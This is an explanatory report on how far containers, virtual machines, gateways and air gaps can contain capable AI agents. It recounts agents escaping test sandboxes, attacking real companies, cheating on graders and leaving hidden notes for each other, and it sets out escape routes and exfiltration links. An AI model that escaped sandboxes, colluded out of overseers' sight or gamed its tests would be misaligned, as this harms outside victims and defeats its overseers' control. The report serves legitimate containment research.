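# How much containment physical isolation gives against a capable AI agent

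## What physical isolation is and what a dangerous-capability test asks of it

Physical isolation means separating a computer from other computers and from unauthorised people by physical measures, such as having no cable or radio link and keeping the computer in a locked room. Military networks and industrial plants have relied on it for decades. AI companies now have a use for it too, because they test agents, which are AI models that run commands and use tools over many steps to finish a task. Isolation for a secure government network has to keep intruders out and secrets in, whereas isolation for an agent test has to contain the agent itself, which is often being tested for its skill at breaking through computer defences.

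### Why so much rests on the environment

Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a pathogen. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Alignment evaluations test whether a model reliably behaves as its developers intend. A model can fail either kind of test and pass the other. It may obediently help a criminal, or it may break rules in an effort to be useful. Since the results are not known yet, whoever designs the test environment has to allow for a model that fails both.

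Testers usually want to know the most a model can do. Commercial models come with protections such as classifiers that block dangerous requests, standing instructions (system prompts), and automated reviewers that check what an agent is about to do. If these protections hold a model back, testers learn little from its low score about what it could do for someone who got around them. Laboratories therefore switch some of the protections off. For example, OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the classifiers that stop high-risk cyber activity in its products. ExploitGym tests whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

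According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), running a model with the ordinary ChatGPT system prompt and surrounding software can reduce its propensity to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Without these protections, the environment becomes the main barrier. People or monitoring programs can also watch a run and stop it, but they have to notice the trouble in time, whereas physical isolation doesn't depend on anyone noticing.

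The agent also has to be able to work in the environment. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which describes software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for running such tests, points out that testers can hardly predict which tools a model will need in a long task, how well it will use them, or whether it will pursue aims of its own. When AISI released the toolkit in 2025, it worried mainly about agents damaging infrastructure by accident, though it was already running tests of deliberate escape.

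### Five degrees of isolation

Most test set-ups run an agent's model and its commands in different places. The model runs on machines that hold its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The commands run in a sandbox, an environment whose limits are enforced by software. In AISI's design, the controlling program runs outside the sandbox and sends commands in as the model requests them. The degrees of isolation below apply to the place where the commands run, and only those from the fourth onwards necessarily apply to the model too.

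A **container** is the lightest form of isolation. It gives a program its own files and its own view of the machine, which removes ordinary access to anything else running there. The program still shares the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. *Isolation Levels*, a guide to the test platform of the AI evaluation organisation METR, explains that code that takes over a kernel controls everything running on it.

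A **virtual machine** runs the program on its own kernel, inside a simulated computer, rather than on a shared one. An agent that takes over that kernel controls only the simulation. To reach the real machine, it needs a further flaw in the software that runs the simulation. AISI recommends this degree of isolation for high-risk evaluations. But none of METR's hardened environments can give a program access to a GPU, the type of chip that most AI work runs on, so a task that needs one runs in an ordinary container instead, and the operator has to permit that explicitly.

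Neither of these determines what the agent can reach over a network, so AISI treats protecting the host machine and controlling the network as separate axes. A virtual machine with an open internet connection protects its host well but does little to stop the agent from reaching other machines. The third degree is therefore a **separate network with one permitted gateway**, so that agents can reach outside machines only through that gateway. In OpenAI's research environment, agents fetched software packages from an internal service that downloaded them from the internet. The gateway is the weak point because it connects to both the agents and the internet. In July 2026, agents exploited an unknown flaw in OpenAI's gateway, reached the internet and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A laboratory may also have a gateway that it doesn't recognise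 as one. METR warns that some model providers run web search or code execution on their own machines, where the sandbox's network rules don't apply, and advises testers to count such tools as network access.

Strict physical isolation starts with an **air gap**, the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between a system and the outside. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and where data crosses "only manually, under human control". Its example is a person carrying a disk across a room. The glossary of the US Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS, 2015) adopted this definition for government use. Under this definition, an air gap removes every automatic path but still allows manual transfer, so an installation can move a great deal of data by disk and still count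 as air-gapped.

Under this definition, an air gap cannot separate an AI agent's model from its sandbox, because commands and output pass between them automatically, perhaps thousands of times in one task. The model's weights and the hardware to run them must therefore be inside the boundary with the sandbox, which excludes any model available only through a commercial cloud service.

The fifth degree puts the air gap inside a **shielded and guarded building**. A working computer gives off radio waves, magnetic fields, sound, light, heat and signals on its power line, which are all called emanations. CNSS calls them compromising when they would disclose the information in the equipment "if intercepted and analyzed". The US government calls the study and control of such leaks TEMPEST, a term that the standards agency's glossary entry, NIST's *TEMPEST*, limits to unintentional emanations. *Tempest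 / Data Security*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE, sorts the countermeasures into shielding, filtering and distance. Distance helps only where someone controls the ground, which is why the building needs guards. CNSS uses the term "controlled space" for the volume around the equipment in which unauthorised people are escorted or kept under continuous surveillance. This last degree removes or greatly weakens the signals and keeps away strangers who might pick them up. The remaining risks are the people with a right to be there and whatever they or the suppliers carry in and out.

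### Three things that "containment" can mean

Containing an agent in an environment can mean any of three things. The first is keeping its weights inside, so that nobody can run a stolen copy. The second, which is much stricter, is keeping every message inside, even a password or a single yes or no. The third is keeping the agent from acting on outside systems, for example by logging in to a server or altering a file there.

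A data diode can serve one of these aims without serving the others. NIST's *Data Diode* defines it as a device that allows data to travel in one direction only. Suppose a laboratory installs one so that test logs stream out to the researchers and nothing comes back. The agent can no longer log in to an outside server, because a login depends on replies, so the third aim is fairly well met. But a message can still leave along the same line as the logs, and so can the weights, given enough time and capacity. If the laboratory reverses the device, nothing can leave by that line, including the test results.

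The model usually runs outside the sandbox, so containing the agent and protecting the weights are separate aims. METR keeps the credentials for calling the model out of the environment the agent can access. An agent that escapes the sandbox can harm outside systems, but to get the weights it would have to break into the machines that run the model. A human thief could steal the weights from those machines without going near the sandbox. Behind an air gap, the weights and the sandbox share one enclosure, which protects both from the internet but puts the weights closer to where the agent runs commands.

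### The confinement problem

The strictest aim, that no message should leave, has its own literature. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The customer can prevent the program from reading more than it needs. The confinement problem, as Lampson named it, is how to stop the program from passing what it has legitimately read to the program's owner. If the program does its job badly, the customer has the bad output as evidence, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

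Lampson sorted the ways a program can leak information into three kinds. The program can write to storage that an outsider reads later. It can misuse a legitimate channel, such as the bill, which the owner has to see. A strict format for bills limits this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes far more drastic measures. The third kind is the covert channel, a path that carries information although nobody meant it for communication. For example, a program can work harder at some moments than at others, which changes the load on the machine, and another program can observe the change. Such a channel is noisy and perhaps very slow, but Lampson noted that a suitable code gets the information through reliably as long as the effect is not zero.

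The obvious remedy is what Lampson called total isolation, a rule that the confined program may not call any other program. He dismissed it as "quite impractical" because even routine requests to the operating system are calls. A weaker rule lets the program call others if each is either confined too or trustworthy. The operating system then has to be trustworthy, so its designers must find and block every channel through it. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify all the channels in a system of even moderate complexity. For the bill and the covert channels, he proposed that the customer fix in advance what goes into them and that the operating system enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down. This can be inefficient, and a customer who can tolerate some leakage has the more efficient option of limiting how much the covert channels can carry.

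The scheme applies quite directly to AI tests. The laboratory is the customer, the agent is the program, and the virtual machine software and the gateway do the operating system's job. The test result corresponds to the bill, since the test is pointless unless a score or transcript reaches people outside. An air gap can be seen as Lampson's weaker rule applied to a whole room. The agent may call on any program in the room, because all of them are behind the same boundary. The laboratory no longer has to trust each program, but it still has to trust the boundary and whoever carries things across it.

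### Sender, path and receiver

CNSS describes a covert channel as one that lets "two cooperating entities" transfer information against a system's security policy. The definition covers channels within a single system, but researchers also use the term for signals that cross an air gap, as when software deliberately varies a computer's emanations. In either case, a leak requires a sender, a path and a receiver. The sender is inside, has the information and can affect the path. The path may be a cable, a disk, a radio wave or a person's memory. The receiver is a person or device outside that picks up the signal and can make sense of it.

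The need for a receiver is easy to overlook because the internet has so many. Millions of servers accept messages from strangers, and some act on what they receive, so an agent with a network path can choose where to send messages and which systems to target. A faint radio signal from a computer in a basement reaches nobody unless somebody has put suitable equipment within range. An air gap therefore removes the network path and, with it, nearly all the receivers that nobody had to set up for the agent.

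Most of the public record of breached air gaps concerns spies and malicious software. An AI agent differs from them in two ways, one that makes a breach easier and one that makes it harder. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, had to cross the gap before it could do anything, whereas the agent starts inside with permission to run code, because the test requires it. The laboratory has therefore already supplied a program that could send data out. But by default the agent has no accomplice outside. People who plant malicious software to steal data can arrange a receiver and know what to listen for, while nobody is listening for the agent unless someone wants what it has. The agent also needs a person, willing or unwitting, to plug in a drive or carry a disk through a door.

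"By default" matters here because a second agent can serve as the accomplice. OpenAI found that, before the Hugging Face intrusion, agents in separate test and training runs had begun leaving each other notes in the package service they shared, although nobody had set them up to communicate. Agents that do this inside one air gap can pool their discoveries but remain inside it. If one of them runs under looser network rules than the rest, however, it is in effect a receiver on the outside.

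## How AI agents left test environments isolated only by software

In 2026, three organisations reported that agents in cybersecurity tests had acted on real systems outside the test. At OpenAI, agents broke through a barrier. At Anthropic, a configuration mistake had left a hole in the barrier. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. All three relied on containers, virtual machines and network rules, and none had an air gap.

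### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI ran each test or training task in its own container and controlled the container's network access separately. According to OpenAI's technical report, the controls addressed uncontrolled outbound traffic, prohibited destinations and poor visibility of what a model did on the network. Some tasks had no internet access, while others had limited access through a controlled web cache. The internal gateway for software packages was a copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service. This gateway was the only permitted route for containers with no other network access.

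The trouble began in ordinary training, before any hacking test. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive. The network block put those files out of reach, which made the task impossible, though OpenAI had not intended that. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but it left a file there. Four days later another agent, which lacked a protein database file, left a note asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, partly using information from the notes, agents had found a flaw in Artifactory that gave them internet access.

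In late June, agents working on ExploitGym, the test of hacking skill, took administrator control of Artifactory. Their traffic crashed it on 4 July. OpenAI's responders took it offline, removed the login that the agents had shared, blocked the known flaw and brought up a rebuilt copy. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. A few minutes after midnight on 8 July (UTC), agents reached the internet again through further flaws they had found in Artifactory, the route they were permitted to use. OpenAI's outbound network controls did block one agent's attempt to connect directly.

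Over the following days the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused one user's account at another company and a customer's application on the cloud service Modal. Inside OpenAI, they took administrator control of a research cluster on 19 July and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

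The agents were looking for answers to their test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes were among those 198. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions. According to OpenAI's shorter account, most of the agents already had the correct answer by cheating, but reasoned that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the intrusion gained them nothing.

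### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI staff saw parts of this early. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the notes and getting internet access that it should not have had. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of machines in the research environment. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. When Artifactory crashed a week later, the leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and testing restarted within three days.

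Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI stopped ExploitGym after an alert about unusual use of Artifactory's credentials. The alert came 54 days after the agents first reached the internet through Artifactory. OpenAI connected the alert to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July and disclosed its involvement the next day.

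OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, although OpenAI improved its monitoring with this incident in mind. Faster detection would not have changed the decision made after the June alert, when the people it reached understood much of what was happening and still let the run continue.

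Most of this account comes from OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) rests on six days of work at OpenAI by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The May sighting and the June decision fall outside those dates.

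Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, calls the July repair a "band-aid" in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). He notes that OpenAI rebuilt the service without fixing a weeks-old, publicly known flaw in its Linux kernel. OpenAI confirms in its report that agents used a recent public kernel flaw on 19 July. Some of the damage therefore came from poor maintenance, which better isolation software would not have fixed.

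### How shared services undid separate sandboxes

Each agent had its own container, and OpenAI intended agents on different tasks to work alone. But many runs shared an Artifactory login, and agents could use it to leave messages for each other without exploiting a flaw. Lampson described this kind of leak, in which a confined program stores data where a program outside can read it, but here the reader was another confined program.

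When runs share a store, a later attempt on the sandbox can start where an earlier one stopped, though a tester may think of each run as a separate attempt. On 10 July, one agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator control. A shared login also makes it harder to tell from the logs which run did what.

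OpenAI cleared the message board when it rebuilt Artifactory, but agents set up a new one on 8 July. The model that drove the incident had been in training while the first board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind that model and found that infrastructure probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had both increased over the run. Some of this behaviour had earned reward, which reinforced it. Wiping a shared service does not remove any habits a model learned while training on it.

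Two more cases at OpenAI seem to involve broken barriers. Transformer, a news site that covers AI, reported that a model in internal use had "circumvented sandbox restrictions" to post its solution to a problem publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. This appears to be the long-running model described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI paused access to that model after failures that its existing tests had not captured, then restored limited access with more monitoring. In September, according to Green, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had reached an outside chatbot through the internet's address-lookup system. Like Artifactory, that system is a supporting service that people can easily overlook when they list connections.

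### Misconfigured barriers and granted access

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records for agents that had reached the internet from tests that should have been cut off from it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, which turned up three incidents. A later assessment by Anthropic (2026) adds a fourth, from January 2026, that the first search had missed. All four took place in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside partner, built all of the exercises involved.

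Anthropic's model, Claude, was told in its prompts that it had no internet access. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open without either knowing, so Claude had no barrier to break. In four runs of one exercise, it attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and obtained credentials and access to a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

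Anthropic now thinks that the models in these incidents interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It had at first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure, because the models' reasoning described the internet as part of a simulation. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but did much the same things. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So telling an agent that it is isolated offers little protection if it isn't, and may do harm by giving the agent a reason to treat a real company as simulated.

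In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that a similar mistake in configuring a test at Irregular had let one of its models reach the internet and exploit a real website. There too, the fictional target's name happened to match a real domain.

AISI had no barrier to the internet in its July tests because it wanted agents to be able to download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models. In ten, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, including attempts to trick a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing data on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff shut everything down within an hour.

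No agent in the AISI runs tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack AISI's own systems. The sandbox protected AISI, as intended, but gave outsiders no protection because the agents could reach them without leaving it. AISI says it had accepted this risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

### How well containers and virtual machines hold

These incidents don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many agents in other runs tried to escape. SandboxEscapeBench provides one for containers. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) placed a container inside a virtual machine and put a short text, the flag, on the virtual machine outside the container. An agent succeeds if it returns the flag, though it is still inside the virtual machine at that point. Each of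 the 18 tasks contains a deliberate weakness of a publicly documented kind, either in the software that manages groups of containers, the software that runs a single container, or the kernel. The agent knows that it has to escape but not which weakness is present.

In the first round, each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. The best models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in about half of their attempts. They escaped easily from carelessly configured containers and succeeded in 40% of attempts at the middle of five difficulty levels, but never at the two hardest levels. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* estimates that the hardest tasks would take an experienced professional one to two hours. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, so a failed attempt is cheap to repeat.

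Within two months of publication, Claude Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once in five attempts. It could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times the original limit, so some of the gain may come from the longer runs. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox stopped responding, typically because the agent crashed it while trying to escape. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure, reasoning that in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's ability to act. Because one model has now solved all the public tasks, testers can learn little from them about further improvement in later models.

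A high score means that an agent can exploit a weak container when told to, with nobody watching. It doesn't measure how likely a well-maintained container is to fail. But weaknesses also get in by accident. While the researchers were developing the benchmark, models found four unintended ways to reach the flag, two of them through default login details that the designers had left in place. The designers had more reason than most to check for such weaknesses, because they were building a test of escapes.

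Agents also leave sandboxes without being told to. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and placed something that would help them finish outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut this by up to 96%. The scenarios were designed to tempt the models to escape, so the rate in ordinary work is presumably lower. Even after that reduction, a laboratory that runs a large number of tests should expect some attempts.

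The usual answer to weak containers is a virtual machine. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as Marchand and colleagues note, recommends that kind of isolation as a bare minimum. In August 2026 an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits tried it against GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model that the company was evaluating for its hacking skill. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes three rounds:

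- In the first round, the agent used a recently published flaw and crashed the host, the real computer on which the virtual machine was running. The engineer counts this as an escape, but the agent did not actually get out.
- The engineer then updated the host. The agent escaped by means of flaws that the software's developers had already fixed, although the fixes had not reached the engineer's version of Linux.
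- Finally, the engineer rebuilt the virtual machine software from its latest source code with only the features it needed. The agent escaped again, this time with the help of several flaws that nobody had known about.

The agent worked for hours at a time with little guidance, while the engineer mostly restarted the machine after crashes. The set-up favoured the agent because it ran on the host with a connection into the virtual machine, so it may have learned things about the host that an agent confined inside could not. The engineer accepted the risk that the agent would cheat, and relied on being able to audit the final method. The test also covered only one machine in one configuration. However, the virtual machine was of a widely used type, and its up-to-date software did not protect it.

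The agent did worse against Firecracker, virtual machine software built with few features to leave less to attack. It crashed the host but did not escape, though the engineer thinks it might have with more time. Trail of Bits therefore recommends smaller designs, rapid updates, time limits and active monitoring. These measures make escape harder and slower, but nobody has published a figure for how long such a sandbox would hold an agent this skilled.

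### What an air gap would have changed

If these tests had run behind a working air gap, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face, GitHub or any other outside system over a network. At OpenAI, agents could still have taken over the package service, but it would not have given them internet access. AISI's agents could not have contacted anyone outside.

In the Anthropic cases, Anthropic and Irregular already believed that the tests were sealed. Anthropic says the incidents would not have happened "had the environments been isolated from the internet as intended", but the same could be said of incidents caused by an accidentally bridged air gap. Verifying that a cable is missing is easier than verifying a long set of network rules, but somebody still has to check. Anthropic's first account lists validating every internet path before a test among the steps that could have prevented the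 incidents.

Much of what the agents did inside OpenAI could also have happened behind an air gap. They would still have shared a service where they could leave notes, and they could still have taken control of it and crashed it. They also interfered with the tests. One agent replaced a trusted test component in Artifactory's store with its own software, although OpenAI found no run that had used it. If this happened behind an air gap, the laboratory would have contained its agents but couldn't fully trust its test results. A cluster takeover could also be more serious behind an air gap, because the model weights would be inside the same enclosure.

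An air gap could even give agents more reason to probe. The first attempts in May followed tasks that the network block had made impossible. Stricter isolation puts more files and packages out of reach, so testers would have to make sure each task can be solved with what is available inside the air gap.

In a post meant to referee other people's arguments about whether sandboxing is enough, Green raises a concern about the content that passes between agents. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog, Green observes that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared package store, and that the instructions changed what the recipients did. Green sees in this "the two halves of a worm", a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine. One half is a message that takes over an agent, and the other is an agent that passes the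 message on. Email or shared documents could carry such messages between agents in everyday use. Green cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on these self-copying messages, but had not seen one in the wild.

Anthropic holds that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. It also holds that secure infrastructure is only one of several necessary layers, and that a model should behave well when the other layers fail. Green's worm shows why sandboxing each agent is not enough if the agents exchange data.

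These cases explain why people ask for an air gap, but they don't test how well one would hold, because the agents had network paths available and so had little reason to look for other routes. Behind an air gap, the packages that Artifactory used to fetch would have to arrive on a disk or drive. If the same drive later goes back to a connected computer, it becomes another shared store that a computer outside the air gap can read.

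## How removable media and delivered hardware crossed real air gaps

In nearly every public case of software crossing an air gap, somebody carried it across on a USB drive. Although the attackers were mostly spies trying to get in, the cases still show a laboratory what each route required and which precautions failed.

### What 17 attack kits had in common

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared all the malware frameworks (sets of malicious programs that work together) then known to target air-gapped networks. It counted 17, including only those with a hidden, offline way to send data from the isolated computer to the attacker, whether or not the attacker could also send data in.

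All 17 frameworks carried data across the gap on USB drives, and all of them attacked Windows. More than three quarters used malicious shortcut or autorun files, either to get into the first isolated computer or to spread from it. A shortcut is a small file that opens another file, and an autorun file can make Windows start a program when someone plugs in a drive. Microsoft had fixed more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcuts over the previous decade. Alexis Dorais-Joncas, who led the ESET team, says in Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems* that many of the frameworks exploited flaws that already had a fix. An isolated computer gets no automatic updates, so old flaws can remain until someone brings in the fix.

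ESET found that all 17 frameworks served espionage and that every attacker was an "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for a well-resourced group that a state typically runs or sponsors. SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage* lists seven frameworks with confident attributions. They include two from DarkHotel, which Dark Reading describes as South Korean, one each from the China-based groups Goblin Panda and Mustang Panda, and one from the Equation Group, which probably has ties to the US National Security Agency (NSA). The origin of another seven, including Stuxnet, is less certain or disputed. The last three are known only from leaked documents, and ESET had no samples of them.

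Seventeen is a minimum, because security companies discover much new malware through reports of suspicious files that their products send over the internet, and isolated computers send no such reports. The oldest framework, USBStealer, dates back to at least 2005, but nobody described it publicly until 2014. The missing reports may also cause USB drives to be overrepresented in the count, because a drive that returns to a connected computer can leave files there for investigators to find, while a radio signal may leave nothing.

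ESET found no publicly disclosed attack that used the channels researchers have demonstrated in laboratories, such as sound or radio waves from an ordinary computer. Some such attacks had been alleged, but nobody had published an analysis of one. The finding seems to hold in late 2026. Campaigns disclosed in 2024 and 2026 again relied on USB drives. The newest channel, which Ahmed (2026) describes in *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs*, is a research demonstration. However, ESET studied malware, so its survey leaves out spying devices with their own transmitters.

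### What happened in the best-known cases

The worm agent.btz got into US military networks in 2008. According to Guri (2018), somebody left an infected drive in the car park of a US base in the Middle East, and somebody else plugged it into a laptop on the network of US Central Command. The worm spread to classified and unclassified networks, and the Pentagon spent nearly a year removing it. Antipov (2026), in *Четырнадцать месяцев позора Пентагона после похода за флешками в соседний ларек*, traces the infection to drives bought at a nearby stall and puts the cleanup at fourteen months. In both accounts, the network's isolation failed because someone used a drive whose history they didn't know.

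Stuxnet went beyond theft and eventually destroyed many centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Most observers believe the United States and Israel were behind it. The drive that carried it exploited a shortcut flaw that let the program run without anyone choosing to open it. The program also carried its own instructions, so it could do its damage without outside control.

Stuxnet also turned up on computers around the world. David Sanger reported in the New York Times in 2012 that it had left Natanz on an engineer's computer, which the engineer later connected to the internet. If so, it left an isolated plant on ordinary work equipment without anyone intending to release it. But in 2014 the security company Kaspersky traced the earliest known infections to five Iranian companies outside the plant, so the worldwide spread may have begun there instead.

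GoldenJackal, an espionage group of unknown nationality, used removable drives as a slow two-way link to isolated computers. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes attacks on a South Asian embassy in Belarus from August 2019 and on a government organisation in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024. At the embassy, a drive first carried in a program that recorded details of the isolated computer. When the drive returned to a connected computer, that computer sent the details to the attackers, who could then choose which programs to send in on the next trip. The group built two separate sets of tools for air-gapped systems within five years, which ESET considers quite unusual.

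A North Korean group has since built tools for the same purpose. The security company Zscaler discovered the campaign in December 2025 and calls it Ruby Jumper. Park (2026) published the findings in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*. The tools use removable drives to carry commands in and stolen data out. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks* does not identify any isolated network that the tools reached, so the case is better evidence of the group's intent than of its success.

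Even a USB drive sold as secure can carry malware. In 2018 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that a group called Tick had targeted a type of secure USB drive made by a South Korean defence company. Tick's malware looked for that type of drive and tried to run a program hidden on it. The malware worked only on Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, which were long outdated but still common on isolated machines. Unit 42 had neither an altered drive nor the hidden program, so it couldn't tell whether Tick had tampered with the drives during manufacture or afterwards. It also didn't confirm that the attack had compromised any isolated network.

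The most recent military case came to light in June 2026, when the newspaper Nikkei reported from leaked documents that Japan's army had used infected USB drives for nearly a year. Cluley (2026) writes in *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks* that staff at a headquarters near Osaka noticed an unusually slow computer in February 2025. Investigators tested eight drives and found the same malicious code on six. Staff had attached the drives to more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data. Japan's defence ministry replied that the malware was an old type that could only copy itself. The ministry found no sign that the malware had spread to the systems or that information had leaked.

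The documents named Ishikawa Prefecture as the supplier, but the prefecture found no record of buying the drives. According to *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明* (三村, 2026), the army instead said in September that one of its members had brought in the infected drive, against the rules. The headquarters had nevertheless registered it as equipment during the response to the 2024 Noto earthquake, and users had skipped a virus check that the rules required without exception. The army could not establish where the drive originally came from.

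This case doesn't meet ESET's definition of an air-gap attack because the malware could not send anything back. It may not have been aimed at the army, either. Cluley, citing Nikkei, notes that online shops had sold counterfeit drives with the same malware at 30 to 50 percent below the price of genuine brands. Precautions designed only against skilled spies could miss an accidental infection like this one.

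### Which links a confined agent would have

In most of these attacks, an outside operator takes over an internet-connected computer. An employee plugs a drive into that computer and then carries the drive to an isolated one, where malware on the drive runs. The drive later returns to the connected computer with the stolen data. ESET also describes rarer "offline" frameworks, in which a person on site replaces the connected computer by preparing the drive, running the malware and taking the data away.

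A confined agent needs an operator less than malware does. In about half of the malware frameworks in ESET's study, the component inside the air gap could only send data out, so it followed a fixed list of tasks. Most of the two-way frameworks accepted only a few simple commands. An agent can examine the machine it is on, write new programs and change its plan without waiting weeks for a drive to come back with new orders, but it would still lack a receiver outside.

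A **connected computer** outside the gap is the link that an agent most clearly lacks. GoldenJackal controlled one before anything crossed the gap, and that computer handled the data when the drive returned. The computer on which a laboratory reads its test results should have no hostile software already on it, so an agent would need something on the drive to take effect on a machine it had never seen. It would get no error messages if the attempt failed, although it might learn something if the same drive came back. Stuxnet is evidence that software can work unattended across an air gap, but its makers had prepared it for particular industrial equipment.

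A laboratory can supply this link by accident if it uses an internet-connected AI model to read and grade the transcripts, because text from the isolated agent then reaches another agent that can act. The message-passing among agents at OpenAI is a reason to take that possibility seriously. A virus scan of the drive would not detect this route, since it requires no malicious program.

The laboratory's own staff carry drives across the gap. Dorais-Joncas gives the example of an administrator who downloads an installer, copies it to a drive and takes it from one isolated computer to the next. Testers have the same reason to bring in software packages, and they also have to take results out. A test with regular deliveries gives the agent frequent opportunities, while spies may wait months for someone to carry a drive across a gap.

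Spies need the drive to come back out because what they want is inside. An agent that is already inside crosses the air gap on the outward trip, and needs an inward trip only to receive a reply. For containing the agent, checking what leaves the laboratory therefore matters more than checking what comes in, which is where the usual advice for secure networks suggests concentrating.

An agent behind an air gap therefore has the skills it needs and probably a drive to carry files out, but no compromised computer outside to receive them. Someone who wanted to steal the weights could provide one by infecting the results computer and waiting. The thief and the agent would not need to coordinate in advance if the thief's malware collected every file the drive brought out.

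### Equipment that arrives already altered

Planted hardware can remove the need for a drive. In 1984 the NSA discovered Soviet devices inside IBM electric typewriters from the US embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. According to the agency's history of the case, Sharon Maneki's *Learning from the Enemy* (2012), 16 typewriters contained devices that sensed what people typed and transmitted it by radio to listeners nearby. The earliest had been in place since 1976. The NSA found the first device only after shipping the embassy's equipment to the United States and X-raying it.

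The NSA has used hidden radio hardware too. David Sanger and Thom Shanker reported in the New York Times in 2014 that it had built tiny circuit boards and USB cards that communicated by radio with a relay station, which could be miles away. These devices worked even when the target computer had no network connection. In most cases a spy, a manufacturer or an unwitting user had to install them. Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden describe staff intercepting shipments of network equipment, fitting implants and sending the equipment on to the buyer.

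The evidence on servers is weaker. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Chinese agents had hidden spy chips on server boards from the manufacturer Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all denied the story, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. The intercepted shipments show that a state can tamper with delivered equipment, but there is no public count of how often this happens.

Hidden hardware is a more serious threat to an air gap than hidden software because it can include its own transmitter. Malware on an isolated computer has to wait for someone to connect a drive or rely on whatever signals the computer can produce. A planted transmitter restores a connection the air gap was supposed to remove, and the people who planted it have presumably arranged to receive its signal. Wiping the computer doesn't remove the transmitter, and virus scanners look for malicious files, not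 extra circuitry.

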